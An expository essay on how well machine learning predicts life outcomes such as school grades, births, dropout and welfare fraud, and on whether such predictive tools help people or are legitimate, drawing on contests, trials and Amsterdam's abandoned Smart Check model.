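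"Irreducible" error here is error that cannot be reduced with these features, so, like Dawid's individual risk, it depends on what the record contains. Lundberg and colleagues found three sources of irreducible error and illustrated them with children identified by pseudonyms.

Some important events happened after the last features were recorded at age nine. The model predicted a GPA of 3.06 for Bella, whose parents were married and had steady jobs. Her father then died, her mother became depressed, and Bella's GPA at 15 was 1.50.

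Other facts existed early enough to be used in the prediction, but the survey didn't ask about them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her an address that got her into a better school. Her GPA was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.

The survey also measured some things too coarsely. At nine, Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model predicted a GPA of 2.71, as it might for a child who was merely distant from her mother, but Hennessey's actual GPA was 1.25.

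Learning error is harder to see in a single family's case, because nobody knows the true average outcome for children with the same record. It arises when there are too few cases for the number of features. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 features to 1,000 and let only pairs of them interact, a linear model would have 500,500 coefficients. The training data covered 2,121 families, and only 1,165 of these had a recorded GPA. Extra questions about neighbours and grandparents would reduce irreducible error, but they would also add coefficients, so learning error could rise unless the study recruited many more families.

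The interviews are good evidence that these sources of error exist, but not of how large each one is. Families can usually find an explanation for bad grades afterwards, and some children whose fathers die keep doing well at school. The interviews also didn't suggest a short list of extra questions that would have much improved the forecasts. Researchers needed a similar contest with far more people to find out how much of the error comes from having too few cases.

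### Who will have a child?

The Netherlands has records on its whole population. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020 would have a child in the next three years. Births are an unusually good target because, unlike grit, they are easy to define and are rarely missing from official records.

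In 2024, 147 researchers submitted 69 models based on a national survey that had asked its members for years about their work, health, relationships and plans for children. The survey data included only 987 people with known outcomes for training and 395 for testing. A smaller group of researchers then submitted 11 models based on government registers, which recorded family ties, jobs, income, benefits and housing, in many cases back to 1995. The training data for these models covered about 4 million people.

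| | Survey | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Best F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| F1 of a simple demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 using only stated intentions | 0.64 | no data |

Both winning models were ensembles of decision trees, a well-established method. One team trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on sequences of life events from the registers. Another turned people's records into text and fine-tuned a language model on it. The transformer and the language model both scored 0.57, slightly below the trees. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so these scores don't show how well a current one could do with the same records.

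The survey models relied heavily on one question, which asked whether and when people intended to have a child. Only 38 percent of the survey entries did better than a regression that used only the answer to that question. When the organisers removed the question from two of the strongest models, performance dropped substantially, even though the models still had hundreds of other answers.

### Comparing the two scores

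The gap between 0.76 and 0.59 exaggerates the survey's advantage, because F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. The best register model identified 64 percent of the people who had a child and wrongly flagged 9 percent of those who did not. Among 1,000 people of whom 150 have a child, it would make 96 correct flags and about 77 wrong ones, for an F1 of just under 0.6. If 220 of the 1,000 had a child, the same error rates would produce 141 correct flags and 70 wrong ones, raising F1 to 0.65.

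Sivak and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer. Many people had left the survey before reporting whether they had a child, so the organisers used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the training data. This lowered the survey model's F1 to 0.68. They then removed some of the parents from the test data to match the 15 percent rate in the registers, and the F1 fell to 0.63. Because the test included so few people, the margin of error runs from 0.56 to 0.69, so this score is not clearly better than the register model's 0.59. The strongest evidence comes from testing both models on the same people, the survey's holdout group, where the survey model had the smaller mean squared error.

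About a thousand survey responses were therefore at least as useful as 4 million administrative records. The register model did need a large sample, since its F1 fell to 0.50 when the organisers trained it on as few people as the survey had. But it improved little beyond about 100,000 people, as did the survey model beyond about 1,000. Adding millions more people to the registers would probably not help these models much.

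In Lundberg and colleagues' terms, a shortage of cases no longer explains most of the register model's error. Better methods might still reduce it, though very different methods had similar scores, and the five best models all missed the same 21 percent of parents. Much of the remaining error is probably irreducible with these features, but it isn't necessarily due to chance. Two women with the same age, job and family record may have opposite plans, and asking them a single question can reveal the difference. When the organisers added the register model's predictions to a version of the survey model, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68, so each source contained information that the other lacked.

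### How much is left to chance?

Even someone who knew everybody's plans could not predict every birth, because conception and pregnancy depend partly on luck. Sivak and colleagues estimated the effect of this luck with a simulation:

1. They drew simulated people from real survey respondents, keeping each person's age, partnership status and intentions.
2. Everyone with a partner and a plan to have a child within three years tried to conceive every month. Fertility, the month of conception and the survival of the pregnancy were random, with probabilities taken from medical research.
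3. People without a partner had no children. Those with a partner but no plan for a child had one only if contraception failed.
4. The researchers fitted a model to the simulated births using age, partnership and intentions. Because nothing else but luck affected the outcome, they treated this model's F1 as a ceiling.

The ceiling depends on the share of births that come from failed contraception. If that share is 1 percent, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If it is 17 percent, the estimated share of all Dutch births that are unplanned, the ceilings are 0.86 and 0.88. The winners of both contests scored well below even these lower figures.

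Real people separate, change their minds and postpone having children, so the true limit may be lower than the simulation suggests. But medical or genetic data might predict some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as random, which would raise the limit. Sivak and colleagues think the simulation's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, suggest that a large gap between the best model and the ceiling is a reason to keep improving models, and a small gap is a reason to stop. That is sensible if the ceiling is close to the true limit, but the ceiling here leaves out luck in love, work and health, so some of the apparent room for improvement may not exist. To reach even the lowest ceiling for the survey, a model would have to raise recall from 66 to 83 percent without losing precision. Over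 all the rounds of the contest, the high-precision models raised recall from 58 to 66 percent.

### From failed models to unpredictable lives

The results of the Fragile Families contest support the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if certain other assumptions hold, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) work out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*.

The scores would first have to hold for other families like those in the study, and this is well supported because the organisers kept the holdout outcomes secret. Luck partly decided which model won, and a GPA model other than the winner came first in more than half of the resampled tests, but this hardly matters because every model predicted badly.

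The scores would also have to hold for other outcomes and other people, and the evidence on this is mixed. Researchers have found similarly modest accuracy for reoffending and long-term unemployment, but much better results for some other outcomes. The families in the study were poorer than average and lived in large cities. Fifteen is also a turbulent age, and adults' lives may be more stable.

Finally, the best model would have to be close to the best possible one, with errors that didn't come from missing features or a badly defined target. The 160 teams covered most of the methods available in 2017, but they had few families relative to the number of variables, and the interviews revealed important facts that the survey had missed. The Dutch contest largely removes the objection about sample size, though only for births. The objection about missing features remains, because the teams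 had no medical records or genetic data, and the register teams had no information about intentions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude more narrowly that models can predict many life outcomes better than chance, but that accuracy is very likely to be low with the data researchers usually have, especially for young and marginalised people. This gives an agency reason to doubt a vendor who promises accurate forecasts of children's lives, but it doesn't show that prediction can't work in a hospital or a tax office. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that wrongly giving up on prediction also harms society.

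### Which outcomes are easier?

Lundberg and colleagues expect outcomes to be more predictable when they closely follow their own past values or are only a short time away. Bella's father, for example, died between the survey and the outcome, which would have been much less likely if the gap had been one day.

Hourly wages may be an example of the first kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite work by Zheng and Cheng on people in their forties, in which a model of hourly wages (on a logarithmic scale) reached an R² of 0.53, more than twice the best score in the Fragile Families Challenge. Total income and employment status were still hard to predict for the same age group, so being older does not by itself make people's outcomes predictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite models that predict with high accuracy which students will drop out. Wisconsin's schools have used such models.

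New kinds of data can also help. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) applies language models to essays by British people born in 1958. The models predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. According to the study, these results may not carry over to today's pupils. But a short essay may contain information that thousands of survey answers leave out, as the question about intentions did in the Dutch contest.

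### What a weak forecast can still do

A model can also rank people usefully despite a low R², particularly when the outcome is a rare event. About 6 percent of the Fragile Families training sample had been evicted, compared with 21 percent who had been laid off and 23 percent who had taken part in job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports these rates and warns that such differences make R² hard to compare between outcomes.

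In an invented group of 1,000 families, 60 will be evicted. A model gives 100 families a risk of 22 percent and the other 900 a risk of about 4 percent, and both figures are correct on average. Its R² is 0.05, the same as that of the best eviction model in the contest. Yet a charity that can visit 100 families would reach 22 of the 60 by following the model, compared with about 6 if it chose at random. The R² is low because the model doesn't identify which 22 of the 100 higher-risk families will be evicted, and because it gives the other 38 evicted families a low risk.

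The Dutch register model was useful in the same sense. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 55 percent did, compared with 15 percent of people overall. A council planning where to open nurseries might find this valuable. An employer who used it to avoid hiring future parents would be discriminating, and would also be wrong about 45 percent of the people it rejected.

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether the achievable accuracy is adequate for the decision, and whether a complex model predicts better than a simple one or an expert. The comparison with experts is important because a caseworker can't foresee a father's death either. Neither contest tested caseworkers, but the Dutch one came close to testing people's forecasts of their own lives. A regression on people's stated intentions to have children beat most of the models but still missed many of the births.

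## Do better predictions lead to better results?

A forecast that is accurate enough for a decision helps people only if somebody acts on it and the action works. To find out whether a predictive tool helps, researchers need to compare what happens to people with and without it. Schools, universities and courts have provided some evidence of this kind, and the city of Amsterdam has released unusually detailed records of a tool it tried and abandoned.

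### A dropout warning system in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. Every year the system estimates how likely each public school pupil in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income, race and school size. Counsellors use it mainly to decide which pupils to look at first when a new class enters ninth grade. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade forecasts for about 215,000 pupils with what later happened to them.

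The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97 percent of the pupils it labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those at high risk. The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. In groups where 80 percent graduated, White pupils scored around 0.35 and other pupils closer to 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach White pupils before others who were just as likely to drop out.

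Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped pupils. The department adds a margin of about 0.03 to each pupil's score and labels the pupil high risk if the total is below 0.785. Pupils just above and just below this cut-off are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably due to the label. Among 1,888 pupils near the cut-off, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6.

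The interval includes zero, but it also includes effects large enough to matter to a school. Five points is about the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. The estimate applies only to pupils near the line, in districts that logged in at least once a year. It doesn't measure how the label affects pupils at very high risk, or what counsellors would do without any scores. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, the schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grades.

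They then asked whether schools need individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the facts and another only on facts about schools and districts, and tested both on about 40,000 pupils. Each model was used to select the 11 percent of pupils it ranked most at risk. In the full model's group, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent in the school-level model's group. For every 1,000 pupils selected, the full model's list therefore includes 390 who will not graduate on time, compared with 320 on the school-level model's list. But if help raises each selected pupil's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, either list leads to 50 extra on-time graduates per 1,000 pupils selected.

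This conclusion depends on the help working equally well for both groups. If it instead works for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate, the full model's list leads to about 49 extra graduates and the school-level list to 40. On the other hand, the pupils on the school-level list had better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help. The school-level model misses struggling pupils in good schools, but the state can respond to its predictions with smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be targeted using individual scores. Five of Wisconsin's 500 or so high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts.

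### One success among eleven universities

*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports that data-driven advising made no difference to graduation overall across the 11 universities in a six-year randomised trial. Liu and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from one of those universities, Georgia State, where the advising raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points.

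The trial began in 2016, and the final analysis covered 10,037 students from low-income families or families without college graduates. Half the students, chosen at random, received an extra adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students. The adviser helped them plan their degree and contacted them when an alert, based partly on a predictive system, suggested they were going off course. The other half received only the university's usual advising.

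| Graduated within six years | Usual advising | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 universities | 70% | 70% |
| Georgia State | 61% | 68% |
| Black students at Georgia State | 55% | 70% |
| Other students at Georgia State | 68% | 69% |

The Georgia State result has a p-value of 0.018. If the programme had no effect anywhere, the chance that at least one of the 11 universities would show a difference this large relative to its margin of error is about 18 percent, so luck is a real possibility. But the programme may also have worked better at Georgia State, which led the project, had already redesigned its own advising in a similar way, and was the only university to continue the programme for all six years, while the others stopped after three.

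Georgia State also gave students in the programme a single adviser. Students at eight other universities kept their old adviser as well, and many preferred to see that person or were confused about the new adviser's role. Some universities had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, or had one that left advisers to search the data themselves. Six lost staff, and the remaining advisers had far more students than planned. Rossman and colleagues found that Georgia State's advisers did not contact students more often than advisers elsewhere, and they credit the quality of its alerts and support.

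They may be right, but the trial compared the whole programme with usual advising, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the alerts. Black students at Georgia State had somewhat more contact with their advisers than other students did (23.3 interactions over four years, compared with 21.2). This might explain part of their larger gain, although the difference in contact is small compared with the difference in results.

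### Showing scores to judges

In courts, new tools often arrive together with other reforms. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67 percent since the state adopted an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. They warn that such declines are hard to separate from wider changes, including changes in how prosecutors work.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial that Imai and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge saw Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores and a recommendation based on them in randomly selected cases, and the court hid the scores in the other cases. The trial ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which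 requires no deposit.

Even this design has limits. The first analysis covers only one judge, whereas the bail studies from New York and elsewhere found that judges differ widely in how many people they release and how well they override an algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that the choice of bond does not determine whether a person goes free, since someone given cash bail may be able to pay it. The trial also had no cases in which the PSA alone decided, so researchers must make further assumptions to compare the algorithm with the judge. When a judge who has seen the score agrees with it, the case does not show whether the judge would have made the same decision without it.

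### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A Dutch national algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could use predictive tools better. It later gave its models, documents and test results to the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, which jointly investigated the project.

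When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back.

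The model predicted whether an application was "worth investigating", which is not the same as whether it involved fraud or even error. The city took the labels from 3,400 past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that the city admitted the labelling was open to interpretation. The labels also existed only for people whom staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half of the training cases were "worth investigating", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients.

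The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and limited it to 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city's public description of the tool, lists several impact assessments and says that after a flag, one employee would check whether the case deserved an investigation, another would carry it out, and a third would decide on the benefit. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates nevertheless advised the city to stop, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

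To test for bias, the city had to choose a measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

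The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last. Chouldechova proved this conflict for COMPAS, and it arises here because the city's labels marked a larger share of non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating. The city chose the measure in the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do. They showed the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

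The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Suppose the data cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and 40 of the first group and 60 of the second are worth investigating. If each of those 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups contribute about 50 cases worth investigating. The remaining 60 Western applicants are weighted by 0.83 and the remaining 40 non-Western applicants by 1.25, so those cases balance too. Nationality then no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to rely on features that correlate with nationality. In the city's tests, reweighting removed most of the gap between the two groups, and the model appeared to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But reweighting also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

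In the spring and summer of 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias was now reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model led to more investigations than before and was barely better at picking the right cases. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, however, says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

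One reason for the disagreement may be that accounts differ on what the pilot compared. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with. According to the register entry, staff checked the applications that the model had flagged. This may explain the difference, since such a check is a human review but not an independent screening of every case.

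The model performed poorly partly because the city had trained it on data in which half the cases were positive, which made the cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. Raising the cut-off would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 120 of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would mean about 146 wrongly flagged women. A gap that large would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time.

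The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The register now lists the tool as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff. The caseworkers took over again, with the biases the city had found in them. Stopping an unproven tool was reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the caseworkers do better.

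### A better model or more places?

Smart Check cost roughly 500,000 euros, and a council member wondered whether the city could have spent the money on staff to meet people in person. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) offers a way to compare such options for programmes meant to find the people in greatest need.

Let β be the share of the population in need and α the screening capacity, the share that the institution can afford to examine or help. The value V of a system is the share of needy people whom it finds. If outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, and the errors are independent of the predictions,

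$$V(\alpha,\beta,R^2)=\frac{\Phi_2\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha),\,\Phi^{-1}(\beta);\,\rho\big)}{\beta},\qquad \rho=\sqrt{R^2}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of the population below it. $\Phi_2$ is the chance that two such variables with correlation ρ both fall below their points, which in this case is the share of the population that is both screened and in need. Write $V_0$ for the value of the present system, $V_{\text{places}}$ for its value if the institution screens an extra share $\Delta_\alpha$ of the population, and $V_{\text{model}}$ for its value if R² rises by $\Delta_{R^2}$ instead. The prediction-access ratio compares the two gains:

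$$PAR=\frac{V_{\text{places}}-V_0}{V_{\text{model}}-V_0}$$

Take 1,000 people, of whom 200 are in need.

| | People screened | R² | Needy people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 0.25 | 87 (43.6%) |
| More places | 400 | 0.25 | 138 (69.0%) |
| Better model | 200 | 0.45 | 109 (54.4%) |

The ratio is 25.4 divided by 10.8, or about 2.4, so the extra 200 places are better value if they cost less than 2.4 times as much as improving the model. If improving the model cost 100,000 euros, for example, the agency should prefer the places as long as each cost less than about 1,180 euros.

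The ratio alone does not show that prediction matters little. Only about a quarter of the 200 extra people screened are in need, hardly more than the 20 percent expected from a random draw. The extra places help because there are so many of them. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also assume that screening someone who is not in need does no harm. That assumption is reasonable for an offer of job counselling, but not for an investigation like those in Amsterdam, where a larger capacity would mean more people being questioned about their bank accounts for no reason.

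Improving a model helps most, compared with expanding screening capacity, when the model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Between these extremes, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that a small increase in capacity finds at least as many additional people in need as an equal increase in R², the share of variation the model explains. The result holds when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3 and 50 percent of people are in need, and the agency can screen no more people than are in need. "Equal" here means that one percentage point of the population is matched with 0.01 of R². These increases could differ greatly in price, so an agency needs to know its own costs to use the result.

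They also tested the idea on German employment records for 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment. Their model used work history, demographics and details of the last job to predict how long each new period would last. It had an R² of 0.15 on later cases, similar to the results of the prediction contests. About 15 percent of the periods lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the 10 percent of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would find 28 percent of these cases, and screening 25 percent would find 56 percent. To find three quarters of them, an office would have to screen about 40 percent of jobseekers.

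A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper found only slightly fewer of the people in need than the more complex model did. An office could make up the difference by screening some extra jobseekers, and staff could see how the tree reached its result. Neither model shows whether finding these people would shorten their unemployment.

### The cost of waiting for accuracy

Institutions can often improve a forecast by waiting for more data. A school knows more about a pupil after three years than after one. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show when this delay does more harm than good. Each person in the model has a fixed chance of failing in each period, for example by dropping out or losing their home. The planner has a limited number of places in a programme. In each period, the planner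 sees a new signal about everyone who has not yet failed and ranks them by risk.

An invented example shows the trade-off between acting early and waiting for better predictions. Of 100 tenants, 20 have a 50 percent chance of eviction each year and the other 80 have a 5 percent chance. A charity has 20 places in a programme that prevents eviction completely, and it wants to prevent as many evictions as possible over three years. If it acts now with a poor forecast, so that only half of the people it picks are high-risk, it prevents about 10.2 evictions. If it waits a year and can then identify every tenant's risk perfectly, it prevents only about 8.5, because half of the high-risk tenants have already lost their homes. With only five places, waiting is better. It prevents 3.75 evictions, compared with about 2.5 for acting now, because enough high-risk tenants remain to fill the places.

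Shirali and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The earlier the planner should act, the more places there are and the more unequal people's risks are. They also show that the ranking itself can get worse even though the planner knows more about each remaining person, because the people at highest risk, who are the easiest to recognise, leave first. Apart from a term that shrinks over time, the ranking can improve after period t only if

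$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{(1-E[p])^2}<\frac{C}{t}$$

where the mean and variance are those of the people still present and C is a constant. The left side measures the damage done by departures, which grows with inequality. The right side is the benefit of one more signal, which falls as signals accumulate.

Shirali and colleagues did not test their model on field data, and real risks change from year to year. The model also doesn't support acting early if the help works only at a certain age. But it strengthens the case for school-level targeting in Wisconsin, because the state knows which school a child attends long before it has the child's eighth-grade test scores.

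### Separating the forecast from the help

In the more successful cases, the people who received the forecasts had the time and authority to act on them. Georgia State's advisers had small caseloads and were their students' only advisers. The supervisors in the Northampton County child welfare trial could arrange services themselves. Liu and colleagues also mention a hospital warning system for sepsis that was followed by a fall in deaths, though the evidence is only a before-and-after comparison.

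Wisconsin, by contrast, gave counsellors a list but left each school to find help for the pupils on it. Staff may also disregard a forecast, as caseworkers in Douglas County did when they thought a score relied too much on old records. In one large trial, employment caseworkers largely ignored even a tool that recommended programmes by their estimated benefit.

This pattern is plausible, but it rests on a few cases that are easier to explain now than they would have been to predict. The other ten universities also hired advisers, most of them with small caseloads at first, but their graduation rates did not rise. The Wisconsin and Georgia State studies also don't show what the same staff could have achieved without forecasts. Testing this would require a trial with four groups of students: one with extra advisers, one with alerts for the existing advisers, one with both, and one with neither.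 If extra advisers alone raised graduation by seven points, the university could save the cost of the alerts. A cheaper trial would give half of the advisers a list of students chosen by the model and the other half a list of the same length drawn at random.

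## When is it wrong to decide about people by prediction?

A trial can show whether a list of names helps students, but not whether a bank, a benefits office or a court may refuse people a loan, an allowance or their freedom because others with similar records defaulted, cheated or reoffended. Wang and colleagues argue that institutions should not make decisions this way unless they can justify doing so. Other critics raise moral or legal objections that would still apply even if the tools worked well.

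### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues coined "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict future outcomes, which institutions then use to make decisions about individuals. A college uses such a system if it trains a model to predict applicants' first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. Admitting everyone above a fixed test score does not count, because people wrote that rule by hand. A model trained to copy admissions officers does not count either, because it imitates past judgements rather than predicting a future outcome. The definition also excludes software used to choose which areas police patrol, because its predictions are about places rather than individuals.

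The researchers reviewed 387 news reports, academic papers, contest descriptions and other documents, and found 47 possible applications. They studied eight that were still in use, well documented, widespread and important in people's lives. These were COMPAS, Allegheny County's child welfare tool, HireVue (hiring), EAB Navigate (student dropout), Upstart (loans), Facebook's suicide prediction, Optum's ImpactPro (medical care) and Velogica (life insurance). Developers of such tools commonly promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to these promises:

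1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave college because of a planned move, which tutoring won't prevent.
2. The recorded outcome may differ from what the institution cares about, as arrests differ from crimes.
3. The training data rarely match the place of use. In some jurisdictions that use the PSA, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its training data.
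4. Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning.
5. Adjusting an algorithm cannot remove the unequal conditions that lead to unequal results between groups.
6. People need a real way to challenge mistakes, and providing one uses up much of the time and money that automation saves.
7. People adapt to the measure. A proposed kidney score would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant.

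They report concrete or partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. They also turned the objections into a rubric of 27 questions, two to five per objection, which developers should answer before a tool is used. Campaigners and journalists can use the same questions to challenge a tool. They conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", so developers and institutions have to justify each tool, rather than critics having to prove harm every time.

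### Do recurring flaws make a tool illegitimate?

Wang and colleagues set a minimum condition for legitimacy instead of adopting a full theory of it. They require a system to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers claim, because the public accepted it on the basis of those claims. They argue that the seven flaws come from steps every developer has to take, such as choosing an outcome to predict and collecting data. New tools will therefore probably have the same flaws and fall short of the same claims.

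The argument is weakest where it infers from a tool's flaws that the tool breaks its promises. Wang and colleagues record whether each problem exists, but not how large it is. Every proxy is imperfect, yet a better target removed most of the measured racial gap in the hospital algorithm. They also mark the evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of tool and flaw, including all seven for the life insurance tool. They explain that this often reflects developers' secrecy rather than weak evidence. Secrecy is a good reason to demand disclosure, but it doesn't show that a tool fails. And because the eight cases are not a random sample, we can't infer from them how often the other 39 applications would fail.

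Whether a developer meets the minimum condition also depends on how much it promises. A vendor that claims to eliminate bias will fail, but a county might pass if it claims only to report a group's rearrest rate. Even then, the county may not be justified in jailing someone based on that rate, since Wang and colleagues treat the condition as necessary but not sufficient.

The presumption is easier to defend as a rule about who must produce evidence. Developers have the data and the code, while a rejected applicant usually has neither, so it makes sense to ask developers for proof even if many tools are acceptable. Wang and colleagues would also set a higher standard for governments than for firms, and raise it when people can't go elsewhere, when the stakes are high, and when the decision imposes a burden such as detention rather than offering an opportunity such as a university place. They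 see little wrong with a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday.

Wang and colleagues also concede that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would keep the flaws or cause other serious harm. This matters because an institution that drops a tool usually still has to decide somehow. In Amsterdam, for example, the caseworkers took over again. Wang and colleagues defend the burden of proof by arguing that all power requires justification, an argument that would also apply to the caseworkers' methods.

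### Reasons, appeals and a person's own conduct

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook that shares two authors with Wang and colleagues' paper, uses Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision. Some are inconsistent, as when two people with the same record get different results because they met different officials. Others are consistent but made for no good reason, as when a coach picks a running team by shoe colour.

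Software largely prevents the first kind, but the second is harder to rule out because a correlation can look like a good reason. Suppose runners in red shoes are faster on average because the best local club gives them to its members. The coach has a reason to prefer red shoes, but a fast runner in blue shoes can still complain that the coach could have watched the race instead of judging by shoes.

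The chapter argues that lending, hiring and admissions usually involve an organisation with written rules, several officials and some way to appeal. This is its reply to defenders of algorithms, who often point out that human minds are black boxes too. It quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons because human decision-makers are inscrutable and prone to bias. Machine learning that replaces an organisation's rules should meet the standards for rules, not the lower standard of one person's intuition. The argument is weaker for bail, where a single judge decides, although judges can also be asked for reasons.

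A person may want to dispute the facts on file, how an official applied a rule, or the rule itself. In one American system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Anyone in the room could have seen that this was misleading. The chapter uses this example to show the dangers of automating hand-written rules, so the problem is not specific to machine learning.

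Machine learning makes it harder to dispute the rule behind a decision. Someone whose income is too high for a benefit can argue that the limit ignores medical bills. But if a model with hundreds of features rates someone as a 31 percent risk, that person has no comparable rule to dispute. A short published score like the PSA's avoids much of this problem, since a defence lawyer can see how many points each fact adds.

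A further objection is that people should answer for what they did, not for what similar people did. Wang and colleagues cite research by Hardt and Kim in which models in many fields were hardly more accurate than models that used only people's circumstances and none of their choices. Wang and colleagues also imagine a state, West Dakota, that replaces its minimum driving age with a predicted accident risk. The state expects 15 percent fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10 percent more of them. But the model gives better scores to people in wealthy neighbourhoods, and teenagers who are refused a licence can't find out why.

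An age limit also judges teenagers by what others of their age have done, but everyone knows the rule, everyone eventually reaches the age, and families can plan around it. The example is therefore a stronger argument against rules that people can't foresee or do anything about than against generalising from groups.

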